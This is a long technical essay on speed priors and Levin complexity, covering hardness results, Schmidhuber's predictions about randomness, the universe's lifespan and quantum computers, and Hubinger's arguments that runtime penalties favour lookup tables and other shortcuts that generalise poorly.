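Filan and colleagues remark that the speed priors and M each succeed at predicting the sequences in some class, and therefore lie outside that class. The argument applies to any class that, whenever it contains a predictor, also contains a sequence built to make that predictor always wrong. For example, every polynomial-time predictor, whatever prior it uses, is always wrong on some polynomial-time sequence.

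S_Fast takes polynomial time on every polynomial-time sequence, but it isn't computable in polynomial time because it takes longer on some other sequences. One of these is the sequence built against S_Fast. Its prior weight at least halves with every bit, so the search for each bit takes about twice as long as the search for the one before. After n bits, the search needs at least 2^n steps.

### Fixing the time limit in advance

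Vovk's 1989 predictor runs in polynomial time because it covers a smaller class of sources. Before seeing any data, the user sets limits on the time for computing a source's probabilities and on how many bits of the source's program that computation may read. If the time limit is a polynomial, such as n², and the bit limit is a multiple of log n, the predictor learns every source within both limits.

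Limiting programs to at most c log n bits leaves only about n^c candidates, and running each of them for n² steps takes polynomial time. The diagonal argument still produces a sequence that defeats Vovk's predictor, but computing that sequence requires running the predictor at every step, which puts the sequence outside the chosen limits.

Filan and colleagues' objection to these arbitrary limits matters for a universal theory of prediction, but it matters less for an agent with a fixed compute budget, which couldn't have run the slower hypotheses anyway and can set the limits to match its hardware.

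Limiting only a program's running time may not make its output efficiently predictable. If one-way functions exist, a short, fast program can turn a secret key into a long string that no polynomial-time predictor can distinguish from coin flips. In their survey of learning and compression, Goldberg and colleagues define a task close to what a bounded agent needs. The data come from an unknown randomised program of at most s bits that runs for t steps, and the learner knows s and t. For most positions, the learner must sample from a distribution close to the true distribution of the next block. Under standard cryptographic conjectures, no efficient learner can do this for all such programs. Vovk's predictor avoids the problem because a program of c log n bits can hold only about n^c different keys, few enough to try them all.

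Filan and colleagues sketch a possible middle way, which is to take a mixture over a chosen class of sources and discount each source by its computation time. If the sources take polynomial time, the same proof gives the same kind of loss bound. How much computation such a mixture would require is an open question.

### How hard is Levin complexity itself?

Instead of summing over programs, an agent could look only for the one with the smallest sum of length and log runtime. That requires computing Levin complexity, Kt(x), or at least deciding whether it is below a given number. Exhaustive search does this in exponential time. Most researchers would be surprised if a polynomial-time algorithm existed, but ruling one out is a longstanding open problem (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, October 2026).

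The diagonal argument for the priors doesn't carry over to Levin complexity (Kt). A string's two continuations have to share its prior weight, so choosing the less likely one at least halves the weight each time. Kt has no such constraint, and adding either a zero or a one may leave it almost unchanged, so a sequence that always takes the more complex continuation might never become complex.

The known unconditional lower bounds for Kt are weak. Brandt (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that no deterministic algorithm decides Kt on every input in linear time. On random-access machines, the bound improves to quadratic time, still far below the exponential time of exhaustive search. Brandt finds the problem attractive because the known barriers to proving other lower bounds don't apply to it.

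More is known about rKt, the randomised version. *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations* (Hu, Manor and Oliveira, 2026) builds on Oliveira's 2019 theorem that no randomised algorithm can tell highly compressible strings from nearly incompressible ones in quasi-polynomial time, which means time n raised to a fixed power of log n. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara raises the bound almost to exponential time, but only for algorithms that give a clear yes or no on every string, including the borderline ones.

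Hu and colleagues also proved a bound closer to an agent's situation, on estimating the complexity of a string x given another string w. If w is the past and x is a possible next block of data, this complexity measures how surprising the block would be. They showed that any randomised algorithm that reliably separates low values from high ones needs time exponential in the length of x, even if it may spend polynomial time on w. Exhaustive search also takes time exponential in the length of x, so there is little room to improve on it. Goldberg and colleagues proved an exponential bound without side information such as w, for a version of the complexity in which programs may guess bits as long as no guess leads to a different output.

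Researchers know much less about hypotheses with a fixed polynomial time limit. Lu and Oliveira point out that the bounds they review for time-limited complexity all let the programs run for longer than the algorithm that measures the complexity. These results therefore don't cover an agent whose hypotheses all run faster than the agent itself. It is an open question whether such an agent faces similar hardness, and the best evidence that it does comes from cryptography.

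In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many other hardness results rested. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions with at most three variables each. The hypothesis stated that solving it takes exponential time in n, but the new algorithms take 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps.

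None of the lower bounds above depends on the hypothesis. The theorems on speed priors, Kt and rKt are unconditional. The cryptographic limits assume one-way functions, which could exist even though 3-SAT is slightly easier than people thought. The improvement is also very small at realistic sizes. For a million variables, n log log n/√log n is still about 97% of n, ignoring constant factors.

Results that did assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis often survive in a weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is consistent with the new algorithms. It rules out algorithms for satisfiability that take 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on inputs of length L, for any fixed ε above zero. The paper shows that many of the old lower bounds follow from this hypothesis with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.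 Faster algorithms for 3-SAT also don't automatically make other problems faster to solve. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples of problems with no known reduction to 3-SAT that would carry over the speedup. Most of them require a connected set of points in a network. Levin complexity has no obvious reduction of this kind, because checking a single candidate program can take exponential time.

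### Learning from observed runtimes

So far the agent has seen only the data and has had to rely on its prior for how long the data took to compute. In *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, Papazov and Flammarion (2025) ask what changes if the agent can also observe runtimes. Their learner sees input-output examples of an unknown function and proposes a program after each one. It succeeds if, after finitely many mistakes, it settles permanently on a correct program.

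E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can learn every computable function, because for any learner, a diagonal construction produces a function that makes it change its hypothesis infinitely often. But an algorithm can learn every function in a class with a fixed kind of time limit, such as all polynomial-time functions, without knowing which polynomial bounds the running time.

Papazov and Flammarion then remove the limit on the class and give the learner a rough upper bound on the runtime behind each example. The bound only has to be correct up to a constant factor, which the learner doesn't know. They compare the learner to a robot that types a question into a terminal and times the answer with its internal clock. With this information, one algorithm can learn every function that a Turing machine computes, including functions that are undefined on some inputs. The result extends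 to other physical computers if a Turing machine can simulate them without too much slowdown.

Time bounds help because a learner without them can never safely reject a program that is still running, which might yet print the right answer. With a time bound, the learner can reject a program that should have finished long ago. This also avoids the diagonal construction, which relies on a function that takes longer to compute than the learner is willing to wait. Here the learner can tell from the observed times how long it needs to wait.

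The method is no more practical than a speed prior, because it looks for the smallest Turing machine that fits the examples, and the number of machines with n states grows faster than exponentially in n. It also works only for programs the agent can time. A robot can time a terminal, but not the program that generates its whole world, because the robot's own clock would be part of that program's output.

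## What does a runtime penalty make an agent believe about physics and the future?

An agent that uses a speed prior expects apparently random events to have a short, fast program behind them. It expects its world to end sooner than it would expect without the runtime penalty, and it assigns very low probability to anything that takes a lot of computation to simulate, such as a large quantum computer. A modest amount of data corrects these beliefs if the true hypothesis is only polynomially slower than the alternatives, but the agent may never accept a true hypothesis whose runtime grows exponentially with the amount of data.

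Schmidhuber worked out the consequences for physics in the 2000 report. He started by assuming that a program computes the entire history of our universe, including everything that looks random, and that S_Fast gives the probability of each possible history. The story of the Great Programmer is meant to support this assumption.

### Randomness with a short, fast cause

A free neutron survives for about fifteen minutes on average, and according to standard quantum physics nothing determines exactly when it decays. Schmidhuber predicts that the moment is set by a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short seed into a long string of bits that look like coin flips, much as a short program can print the random-looking digits of π. The same generator might time the decays of neutrons that are far apart, in which case their decay times would be related in a way nobody has noticed.

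The prediction follows from the penalty for storing noise bit by bit. A record of a million truly random bits has a penalty of about a million bits under S_Kt and two million under S_Fast. If a 1,000-bit generator prints the same record in 2^40 steps, the penalty falls to 1,040 bits under S_Kt and 2,040 under S_Fast. M also overwhelmingly favours the generator over true randomness, so the runtime penalty adds only the expectation that the generator is fast.

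The comparison also assumes that some short generator prints the record, which is false of almost all possible records. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, acknowledges that this is a stronger assumption than Solomonoff's, which requires only that the probabilities be computable, so the data themselves can be random. Without the stronger assumption, an agent that has found no pattern in a million decays has little reason to think there is one. Even if the agent believes in a hidden generator, it may have to try about 2^256 seeds before it can predict the next decay, provided the generator is good and its seed is 256 bits long.

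Schmidhuber applies the same reasoning to quantum measurements. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. Schmidhuber replaces this splitting with separate programs whose outputs agree up to some point and differ afterwards. For 100 measurements that each have two equally likely outcomes, quantum mechanics gives all 2^100 sequences of outcomes the same probability, but S_Fast makes the few sequences with short, fast programs far more likely than the rest.

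Schmidhuber therefore suggests looking again for regularities in data on entangled particles, whose measured properties remain correlated over long distances. Bell's theorem restricts what such a search could find. Roughly, it shows that the correlations can't arise if each particle carries properties that fix its result for every possible measurement and the experimenters choose their measurements independently of those properties. A single program that computes both outcomes doesn't have to obey this restriction, so Schmidhuber expects any regularities to be nonlocal.

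A failed search for the generator would be only weak evidence against the prediction. The second billion bits of π look random to anyone who doesn't know where they come from, and gaps in the data can hide even a trivial pattern, as when only 7, 19, 54 and 57 are visible from a list of the numbers 1 to 100. Nobody can say in advance how long a search would need, and Schmidhuber adds that the universe's program might even prevent its inhabitants from discovering the generator. The 2003 paper calls the prediction verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable within a fixed time, and attributes the lack of evidence mainly to how few people have looked. That may be so, but the prediction is very hard to test if no failed search can refute it.

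### Short futures

Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so under the 1/t postulate the total probability of all n-bit strings is at most about 1/n. This total shrinks to zero as n grows, so infinite histories have probability zero. A speed prior reduces the weight of every program as it runs, whereas M loses weight only when a program stops printing.

Let t(N) be the number of steps a program needs to compute the first N moments of a universe. The program's weight is proportional to 1/t(N), so if it has already computed n moments, the chance that it reaches moment N is t(n)/t(N). If every moment takes the same number of steps, this is n/N. Our universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so it would have a 50% chance of reaching twice that age and less than one chance in a thousand of reaching 14 trillion years. Schmidhuber's general result is that the universe has a probability of at most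 2^(−k) of lasting 2^k times longer than it has so far.

The bound applies to computing time, which Schmidhuber distinguishes from the universe's age. If later moments take more computation than earlier ones, as they might in an expanding universe, doubling the age more than doubles the computation, and the chance of reaching that age falls below one half. If instead the early universe was much harder to compute than the later one, and we still live in the early part, the future may be longer than the bound suggests. Without evidence to the contrary, Schmidhuber guesses that our universe is among the fastest to compute, with a constant amount of computation per bit.

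The 2000 report concedes that the prediction isn't verifiable. Each time the universe survives long enough to double its age, we gain only one bit of evidence against the prediction, relative to a theory in which the universe is certain to last, so the next bit would take another 13.8 billion years.

### A hazard that falls with age

Schmidhuber's 2003 paper also describes AIS, a version of AIXI that predicts with the speed prior instead of M. If such a planner expects no reward after its world ends, the possible end acts as a hazard, a chance at each step of losing all future reward. How this hazard changes as the world ages depends on how quickly the computation grows.

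| Steps needed for the first N moments | Chance of reaching twice the present age n | Hazard per moment at age N | Expected remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to N | 1/2 | 1/N | infinite |
| proportional to N² | 1/4 | 2/N | n |
| proportional to 2^(cN), for small c | 2^(−cn) | constant, about 0.7c | about 1.4/c |

In the linear case, an agent of age n values a reward at age N at n/N as much as the same reward now. An agent that is a million steps old would give up a reward now for one a million steps later only if the later reward were at least twice as large. At an age of 100 million steps, it would accept the same delay for an extra 1%. So the agent becomes more patient as it gets older.

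People who discount the future in a similar way often change their minds as a reward approaches, but this agent doesn't. A reward at age 2 million is worth twice as much to it as the same reward at age 4 million, whether it calculates this at age 1 million or 1.9 million, because surviving in the meantime raises both values by the same factor.

In the linear case, the expected remaining time is infinite even though the world is certain to end. The world is half as likely to reach each doubling of its age as the one before, but each doubling lasts twice as long, so each adds the same amount to the expectation. A planner that receives the same reward at every step therefore has an infinite expected total reward, and the runtime penalty alone doesn't give it a finite horizon. In the exponential case, the hazard is constant, which amounts to ordinary exponential discounting.

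How long a future the agent should expect also depends heavily on when the program starts. If the best hypothesis generates only the agent's own record, a young agent should expect a short future because its past is short. If the hypothesis simulates the universe from the Big Bang, most of the computation is already done when the agent makes its first observation. Assuming each simulated year takes the same amount of computation, the chance that the simulation ends within the next century is then less than one in a hundred million, and the planner can ignore it.

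All of this depends on treating lost probability as the chance that the world ends. The usual fix for semimeasures is to rescale the predictions, which amounts to assuming that there will always be another observation. This removes the hazard but not the preference for futures that take little computation. In *In the beginning was the code*, the transcript of a 2012 talk, Schmidhuber (2013) argues that the world is unlikely to dissolve suddenly into randomness, because random futures have no short program. But a future in which everything suddenly freezes takes very little computation. If each new moment takes more computation than the last, a rescaling agent will eventually consider the frozen future more likely than the ordinary one, once the computing time saved outweighs the bits needed to specify when the freeze begins.

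### The prediction about quantum computers

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Describing the joint state of n qubits can take up to 2^n numbers, called amplitudes, so a program that tracks all of them doubles its work with every qubit added. By 2003 Schmidhuber was predicting that large-scale quantum computation wouldn't work well, because it would need exponentially growing resources in "parallel universes".

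In the 2012 talk, Schmidhuber said more bluntly that quantum computation would never work well, called it "sexy, but dead", and pointed out that the largest number a quantum computer had factored was still 15. In the Serious Science lecture, he made the narrower claim that machines for simulating quantum systems may work nicely, but universal quantum computers that could break cryptographic codes will not.

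The blunt version has held up badly. In July 2026 IBM (2026) announced that it and researchers from the University of Chicago had run a circuit on 70 logical qubits, which are qubits protected by an error-correcting code. The circuit had 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, a kind of operation without which circuits like this are easy to simulate classically. The run took about 15 minutes, and the code reduced the error rate by a factor of ten. IBM describes the task as infeasible for the leading classical methods. Simulating the circuit by tracking every amplitude would mean updating about 10^21 numbers at each operation. In November Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, reported a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% on Quantinuum's Helios processor. Ur Rehman (2026), in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*, describes a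 universal fault-tolerant computation on the same machine. The computation corrects its own errors and uses operations from which any quantum algorithm can be built.

The narrower version is still open. A quantum computer would break the widely used RSA codes by running Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers in polynomial time. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 3.14 days on about 23,000 cat qubits, a superconducting design in which one of the two main kinds of error is very rare. No such machine existed at the end of November 2026, according to *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026). *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) also treats a scalable machine for Shor's algorithm as hypothetical.

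A fast classical method for factoring would invalidate this test of the speed prior, because a universe could then reproduce a code-breaking quantum computer's results with little computation. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of a polynomial-time method as of 25 November. IBM's result is similarly inconclusive, since beating the leading classical methods doesn't prove that no fast one exists.

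### How much evidence corrects the bias

We can work out how much data an agent needs to overcome a runtime penalty. Let T be a true but slow hypothesis and F a false but fast one. Under S_Kt, the weight of a hypothesis after n symbols is roughly 2^(−length)/runtime, multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights gives

log-odds of T against F = (ℓ_F − ℓ_T) − log(t_T/t_F) + n·d.

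Here ℓ_T and ℓ_F are the lengths in bits, t_T and t_F are the runtimes for the first n symbols, and d is the average number of bits per symbol by which T's log loss is lower than F's. Under S_Fast the length difference counts twice. The bits that encode noise also count twice, which changes the formula further if the hypotheses are probabilistic.

A polynomial slowdown hardly matters. Suppose T and F are equally long, T takes n² times as many steps to produce n symbols, and T predicts better by 0.01 bits per symbol. The penalty for T's extra steps is 2 log n bits, so T overtakes F after about 2,200 symbols. After a million symbols, T has gained 10,000 bits from better predictions and lost about 40 to the penalty.

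If T's runtime is 2^(cn) times F's, the penalty is cn bits and the log-odds for T become (ℓ_F − ℓ_T) + n(d − c). In the long run, the agent favours the true hypothesis T only if T's predictive advantage, d, exceeds c bits per symbol. With c = 0.05 and d = 0.02, the log-odds fall by 0.03 bits per symbol, so after 10,000 symbols the agent has moved 300 bits towards the false hypothesis, and more data will move it further.

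The gain from predicting well is also limited, because the penalty for simply copying out the data is only about one bit per bit of data. Under S_Kt, a hypothesis whose runtime more than doubles with each new bit of data therefore gets less weight than copying in the long run, even if it predicts every bit correctly. Under S_Fast, the penalty for copying is about two bits per bit of data, so the runtime has to more than quadruple for this to happen.

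The state of a 300-qubit quantum computer can have 2^300 amplitudes, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Simulating a circuit with 3,000 operations by tracking these amplitudes takes about 2^312 steps. Let T be ordinary quantum mechanics, and let F be quantum mechanics with an extra 50-bit rule that any machine with more than 100 qubits produces only coin flips. Suppose computing the world's history so far has taken 2^100 steps under either hypothesis.

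Before anyone switches the machine on, T is ahead by 50 bits because it is shorter. But T needs about 2^212 times as much computation to compute the first run as it needed for all of history so far, while F needs almost none. An agent that treats lost probability as the end of the world is therefore nearly certain that the world will end when the machine starts. An agent that rescales its predictions favours F over T by 162 bits if the run goes ahead. It also has a strong reason to expect that the run won't go ahead, since a power cut is compatible with quantum mechanics and takes much less computation than the run.

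If the machine runs anyway, the agent changes its mind quickly. For a typical random circuit without errors, quantum mechanics predicts the output of each run better than coin flipping does, by about 0.61 bits on average. The runtime is exponential in the number of qubits, but that number is fixed, and further runs add only the logarithm of their number to the penalty. The penalty therefore stays almost constant while the evidence accumulates, and T overtakes F after about 280 runs. Errors in the machine would reduce the gain per run and increase the number of runs needed.

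The ordinary matter around the agent is harder to simulate exactly, because the simulation would have to include more and more interacting particles as the record grows, perhaps an enormous number for each bit the agent observes. Tracking the amplitudes would then multiply the runtime by far more than two per bit. Unless a much faster exact method exists, an agent using S_Kt would never accept the exact theory for its whole environment. It would settle on faster approximations, which might predict well until an experiment showed where they differ from the exact theory.

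### Short laws that take long to compute

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that quantum mechanics counts against the speed prior. The equations of the standard model of particle physics fit on a single page but are notoriously hard to simulate. Physicists know many approximations that give nearly the same results much faster, but we have no evidence that nature follows any of them. A prior that favours short programs and ignores their runtime therefore looks much better for predicting fundamental physics than one that favours fast programs.

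Hubinger thinks the collapse of the wave function is the opposite of such a shortcut, since on Everett's view the universe goes on computing every branch after a measurement. This part of the objection depends on a disputed interpretation, but the rest doesn't. Even if only one outcome survives, the probabilities of the outcomes depend on how all the amplitudes combine before the measurement, and a classical simulation has to account for that. IBM's circuit is a small test of this point, and the machine showed no sign of a shortcut at 70 logical qubits.

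Hubinger's post also contains a reply that concedes the point about fundamental physics but defends the speed prior for higher-level phenomena. Evolution selected brains and bodies to use little energy, and energy efficiency tends to go with speed. The brain can store a great deal but performs sequential steps slowly, so it must rely on procedures with few steps. A prior that favours fast programs may therefore suit animals, people and other systems that had to limit their computation.

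The reply is plausible, but it supports two different penalties. Limited energy restricts the total number of operations, which is close to what S_Kt and S_Fast measure. Slow neurons restrict the number of sequential steps, but billions can work in parallel, so their slowness is a reason to penalise circuit depth. The reply also leaves open what an agent should do if it has a single prior for everything it observes. Its observations may include both a person's behaviour and the output of a quantum computer, and a penalty that helps with the first can delay learning about the second.

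One could also answer the objection by changing the reference machine. On a quantum reference machine, the 300-qubit circuit takes about 3,000 steps instead of 2^312, so its penalty drops from 312 bits to about 12. *a computational complexity argument for many worlds* considers this option but calls it awkward, because a prior shouldn't depend on what we have learned from experiments. People worked out classical computation without quantum physics, and classical computation is simpler to describe.

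The post keeps the classical machine and instead weights universes by the number of observers they contain per step of computation. It assumes that some problems are easy for a quantum computer and hard for a classical one, so a classical simulation of a quantum world must compute a vast number of branches. If only one branch contains observers, nearly all of that computation produces none, and the world gets very little weight. If every branch has its own observers, the number of steps per observer is reasonable. The post concludes that an agent with this prior should believe in many worlds, but acknowledges that its way of counting observers is contentious.

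This argument is weaker for a quantum computer than for the rest of the world. While the computer runs in isolation, its amplitudes contain no observers, and a factoring run ends in only a few kinds of result. Such a run seems to add a lot of computation without adding proportionally many observers, so much of the penalty would remain.

*Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* reverses the objection by arguing that if our universe runs on a classical computer and slow universes are unlikely, then observing quantum phenomena is evidence that a classical computer can simulate them quickly, and therefore that BQP equals BPP. BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time, and BPP is the corresponding class for a classical computer that can flip coins. In the example with 300 qubits, suppose an agent gives equality one chance in a billion, or about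 30 bits against, and thinks that equality would shorten the run from 2^312 steps to 2^100. Once the machine has run successfully, the agent should favour equality by about 180 bits. It would then be almost certain of an unproved mathematical statement because a laboratory device worked, which is a good reason to doubt that the runtime penalty describes how universes come about.

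## What does a runtime penalty make an agent believe about things it has not observed?

A steep runtime penalty makes an agent favour programs that compute only what its data so far have required. These programs fit the past data but fail on cases that haven't come up yet. S_Kt is much less prone to this because its penalty grows only logarithmically with runtime. Under S_Kt, a shortcut that makes a program s times faster reduces the penalty by log s bits, so it helps only if it takes fewer extra bits than that to describe. A shortcut that needs 30 bits of extra code has to make the program a billion times faster. Under a penalty of one bit per step, the same shortcut only has to save 31 steps.

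In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger argues that speed priors often generalise badly even on very simple problems. The post's examples are programs that store answers instead of learning a rule, unroll a loop to a fixed length, or leave out interactions that haven't mattered so far.

### Stored answers

Suppose an agent has seen n yes-or-no answers, generated by a 200-bit rule that takes 2^20 (about a million) steps per answer. A look-up table of the answers has about n bits and takes about n steps to print. Under M, the rule outweighs the table after 200 answers. Under S_Kt, the total penalty is 200 + 20 + log n for the rule and n + log n for the table, so the rule outweighs the table after 220 answers. The runtime penalty therefore delays learning by only 20 answers.

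Under a per-step penalty, the agent never switches from the table to the rule, because each new answer adds about two bits to the table's penalty and a million to the rule's. The table contains no information about the next answer, so the agent keeps guessing. S_Kt has this problem only with rules whose runtime grows exponentially, because copying out the data eventually incurs a smaller penalty than running them.

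Hubinger concludes that a strong enough penalty on circuit depth or Turing machine time produces a lookup table with every answer memorised. A commenter on the post objects that looking up an answer also takes time. A circuit needs about log₂ n layers to find one entry among n, or about 30 layers for a billion entries, but finding the last binary digit of a number takes the same number of layers however large the number is. Someone replying to the comment agrees but doubts that realistic tasks can be done in so few layers.

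According to the comment, look-up takes even longer in a physical machine because signals have to cross the space that the table fills. The time grows with the cube root of the table's size, or with the square root if heat limits the density of the gates. Look-up in a table of a billion entries then takes about 1,000 or 32,000 units of time instead of 30.

On real hardware, look-up time grows little with table size at the sizes people use. *V-LUMEN* (2026), which adds a stored table to a model that processes images and text, varied the table's size 40-fold and found that look-up time changed by less than 1%. Working out which rows to read took 10.7 of the roughly 11.2 milliseconds. *Memoization Without Keys* (2026) tested in-memory tables of up to 1.9 billion function values and broke a query down into 23 nanoseconds of arithmetic plus one memory access. These results suggest that look-up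 time gives an agent on an ordinary computer little reason to avoid a table that fits into its memory. They don't refute the physical argument, because a memory chip is the same size however much of it a table fills.

A penalty on circuit size discourages lookup tables more reliably than a runtime penalty does, since most tables of n answers need at least about n/log n gates, or more than 30 million for a billion entries. Hubinger also likes circuit size because the number of gates is a kind of description length. Turing machine time alone doesn't give a usable probability distribution, so one has to add a penalty for program length and decide how to balance the two.

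### Unrolled loops

A program can replace a loop with enough copies of the repeated instruction to cover the longest run in the data. This avoids the test at the end of each pass, but the program fails on any case that needs more passes. Under S_Kt, it also gets much less weight than the loop. Writing out a 50-bit instruction 100 times instead of once adds 4,950 bits to the program, and even if this halves the runtime, it saves only one bit.

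Circuits have no loops, so the choice of penalty matters more. In a circuit that adds two 20-digit numbers, a carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to nine. This happens for one random pair in ten, so carries rarely pass through many columns. If no carry in the data passed through more than five columns, a circuit that works out each carry from only the six columns to its right fits all the data. This circuit is shallower than one that handles carry chains of any length, so a depth penalty favours it, even though it gets 99,999,999 + 1 wrong. A size penalty instead favours the schoolbook method, which uses fewer gates because it calculates each carry once and passes it on.

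Trained networks with few layers can fail in a similar way. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) trained shallow Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to simulate automata, simple machines that update their state with each symbol they read. The networks learned shortcuts that skip the step-by-step calculation, and their accuracy dropped sharply on test sequences that did not resemble the training sequences. Networks that were made to write out the intermediate states and attend mostly to recent symbols learned the step-by-step solution. That solution stayed accurate on the new sequences but had none of the shortcut's speed advantage.

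### Bouncing spheres

Hubinger's main example is a set of perfect spheres bouncing in a cube. During training, most of them collide only with close neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions, since limiting the checks to neighbours takes extra code. But a program that checks only neighbours is faster and fits the training data just as well.

Suppose 1,000 spheres start in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Testing every pair takes 499,500 checks at each moment, while testing only the pairs that started next to each other takes 2,700, or 185 times fewer. Suppose also that each check takes one step and that limiting the checks to those pairs adds 30 bits to the program.

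| Penalty | Cost of the extra code | Gain from fewer checks | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| length only (M) | 30 bits | none | all pairs, by 30 bits |
| length + log runtime (S_Kt) | 30 bits | 7.5 bits | all pairs, by 22.5 bits |
| 2 × length + log runtime (S_Fast) | 60 bits | 7.5 bits | all pairs, by 52.5 bits |
| length + 5 × log runtime | 30 bits | 37.7 bits | neighbours, by 7.7 bits |
| length + runtime (per-step) | 30 bits | 496,800 bits per moment | neighbours, overwhelmingly |

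A penalty on circuit size also favours checking only the neighbours, because every check needs its own gates. A depth penalty favours this only slightly, because the checks can run in parallel, and combining the results for one sphere takes about ten layers for 999 checks and three for six.

Once the spheres mix, the limited program lets two spheres that started far apart pass through each other. Observing one collision between such a pair refutes the program, and an agent that can act could cause one by shaking the box. But under a per-step penalty, the next best program is the same one with an exception for the pair that collided, which needs only one more check per moment. The agent will keep adding exceptions for a long time before it accepts a general rule.

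How long the agent keeps the shortcut depends on the speed of the fastest general program. Physics engines often sort objects into cells by their current positions and check for collisions only within a cell or between adjacent cells. A program that does this is fast and still works after the spheres mix. If it takes 10,000 steps per moment, the agent switches to it after about 7,300 exceptions. The example therefore depends on the shortcut being a fixed list of the original neighbours, because checking whichever spheres are currently close would work well.

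The post replies that sufficiently varied data, with a lot of mixing, would let even a circuit-size prior learn the problem fully, and that such a prior already handles collisions at new positions within a neighbourhood. It adds that nobody can run the ideal simplicity prior, so the fair comparison is with other priors that people can implement. I expect the reply about varied data to hold in general, but how much variety the agent needs depends on how steep the penalty is.

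S_Kt can sometimes favour the wrong program too. In a gas of 10^22 molecules, checking only the original neighbours reduces the work by a factor of more than 10^21. This gains about 70 bits, more than the 30 bits of extra code, so S_Kt would favour the fixed list over checking all pairs until the molecules mixed. But an exception for one pair of molecules takes about 146 bits, so after the first unexpected collision S_Kt should favour the program that sorts by current position.

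### Worlds with missing detail

In a full simulation of the universe, nearly all the computation goes into things that an agent never sees. M doesn't penalise this computation. As Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, once the code describes one galaxy, another billion don't make it longer. The essay's main example is a photon that flies into empty space until the expansion of the universe puts it permanently out of reach. If the photon vanished at that point, the laws of physics would need an extra rule, so an agent using M should believe that the photon still exists.

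A program needs an extra rule to skip unobserved detail, but under a runtime penalty the time this saves counts in its favour. This has led to the idea that speed priors favour low-fidelity worlds, in which unobserved detail never gets computed. If two programs are equally long and fit the data equally well, the one that skips the detail gets more weight by definition. The further claim that such a program is short enough to outweigh those that compute the detail is conjecture, and for S_Kt it often looks false.

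Skipping 99.9% of the computation gains only ten bits under S_Kt. Skipping one photon out of the roughly 10^89 in the observable universe gains about 10^(−89) bits, so S_Kt gives no practical reason to delete it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly guesses that a logarithmic penalty on memory wouldn't change most judgements.

A world that needed much less computation would have to leave out almost everything. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) suggests that a simulation of human history could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant objects in highly compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks. Computers are an exception, because their results depend on unobserved parts working correctly, so the simulation may have to track every logic element. Bostrom roughly estimates that the whole simulation would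 take 10^32 to 10^35 operations.

Bostrom's estimate concerns what advanced civilisations could run, but we can also use it to test the conjecture. If a full simulation takes 10^120 steps, a version that takes 10^35 steps gains about 282 bits under S_Kt. The extra code has to fake a consistent sky, detect when someone is about to look closely at something, and invent detail that agrees with everything people have already seen. It would have to fit into 282 bits, about 35 characters of plain text, which seems very unlikely. Under S_Fast it would have to fit into half that.

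The conjecture is more plausible if each additional particle multiplies the work, as it can when a program tracks quantum amplitudes. Leaving out one qubit then halves the runtime, which saves one bit of penalty. Leaving out 10,000 saves 10,000 bits, which is enough to encode quite an elaborate approximation. This applies only to particles whose states the program has to track jointly. If the particles don't interact, the program can simulate them separately, and each one adds to the work instead of multiplying it.

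Even an agent that believes in a low-fidelity world needn't expect a blank sky when it points a telescope somewhere new. If computing history so far took 2^100 steps and filling in a new galaxy takes 2^60, the galaxy adds about a trillionth of a bit to the penalty under S_Kt. Under a penalty of one bit per step, it adds 2^60 bits, and the agent would be almost certain that it will see something that takes much less computation.

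A program that predicts one agent's observations can skip anything that can never affect that agent, such as a photon that has moved permanently out of reach, and still make exactly the same predictions as the full simulation. A speed prior assigns probabilities only to observations, so an agent that concludes the photon has stopped existing must also be assuming that only what its favoured program computes is real.

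An agent's beliefs about things it can never observe can affect its decisions. Yudkowsky gives the example of a spaceship that sets out to found a colony so far away that no message could ever come back. An agent that cares about the colonists has a reason to launch the ship only if it thinks they will exist after they are out of reach. This example counts against the view of one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who sees no point in arguing about a difference that nobody could experience. Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, finds proposals that leave faraway galaxies without much detail "metaphysically confusing", and the prior's mathematics doesn't remove that confusion.

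### The argument from double descent

In early 2022 Hubinger also argued from experiments with neural networks that selecting for speed leads to bad generalisation. The experiments show a pattern called double descent, in which error on new data falls as the network grows, rises to a peak at the size where the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again. If larger networks are slower, the fastest network that fits the data is the smallest one that does, so its error on new data is at the peak.

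A comment on the post objected that the experiments varied the networks' width, and that networks of the same depth run at about the same speed. This is right if speed means the number of sequential steps. A wider network performs more operations in total, but a tenfold increase in operations adds only 3.3 bits to its penalty under S_Kt. Hubinger replied that the argument doesn't apply to depth, because networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well.

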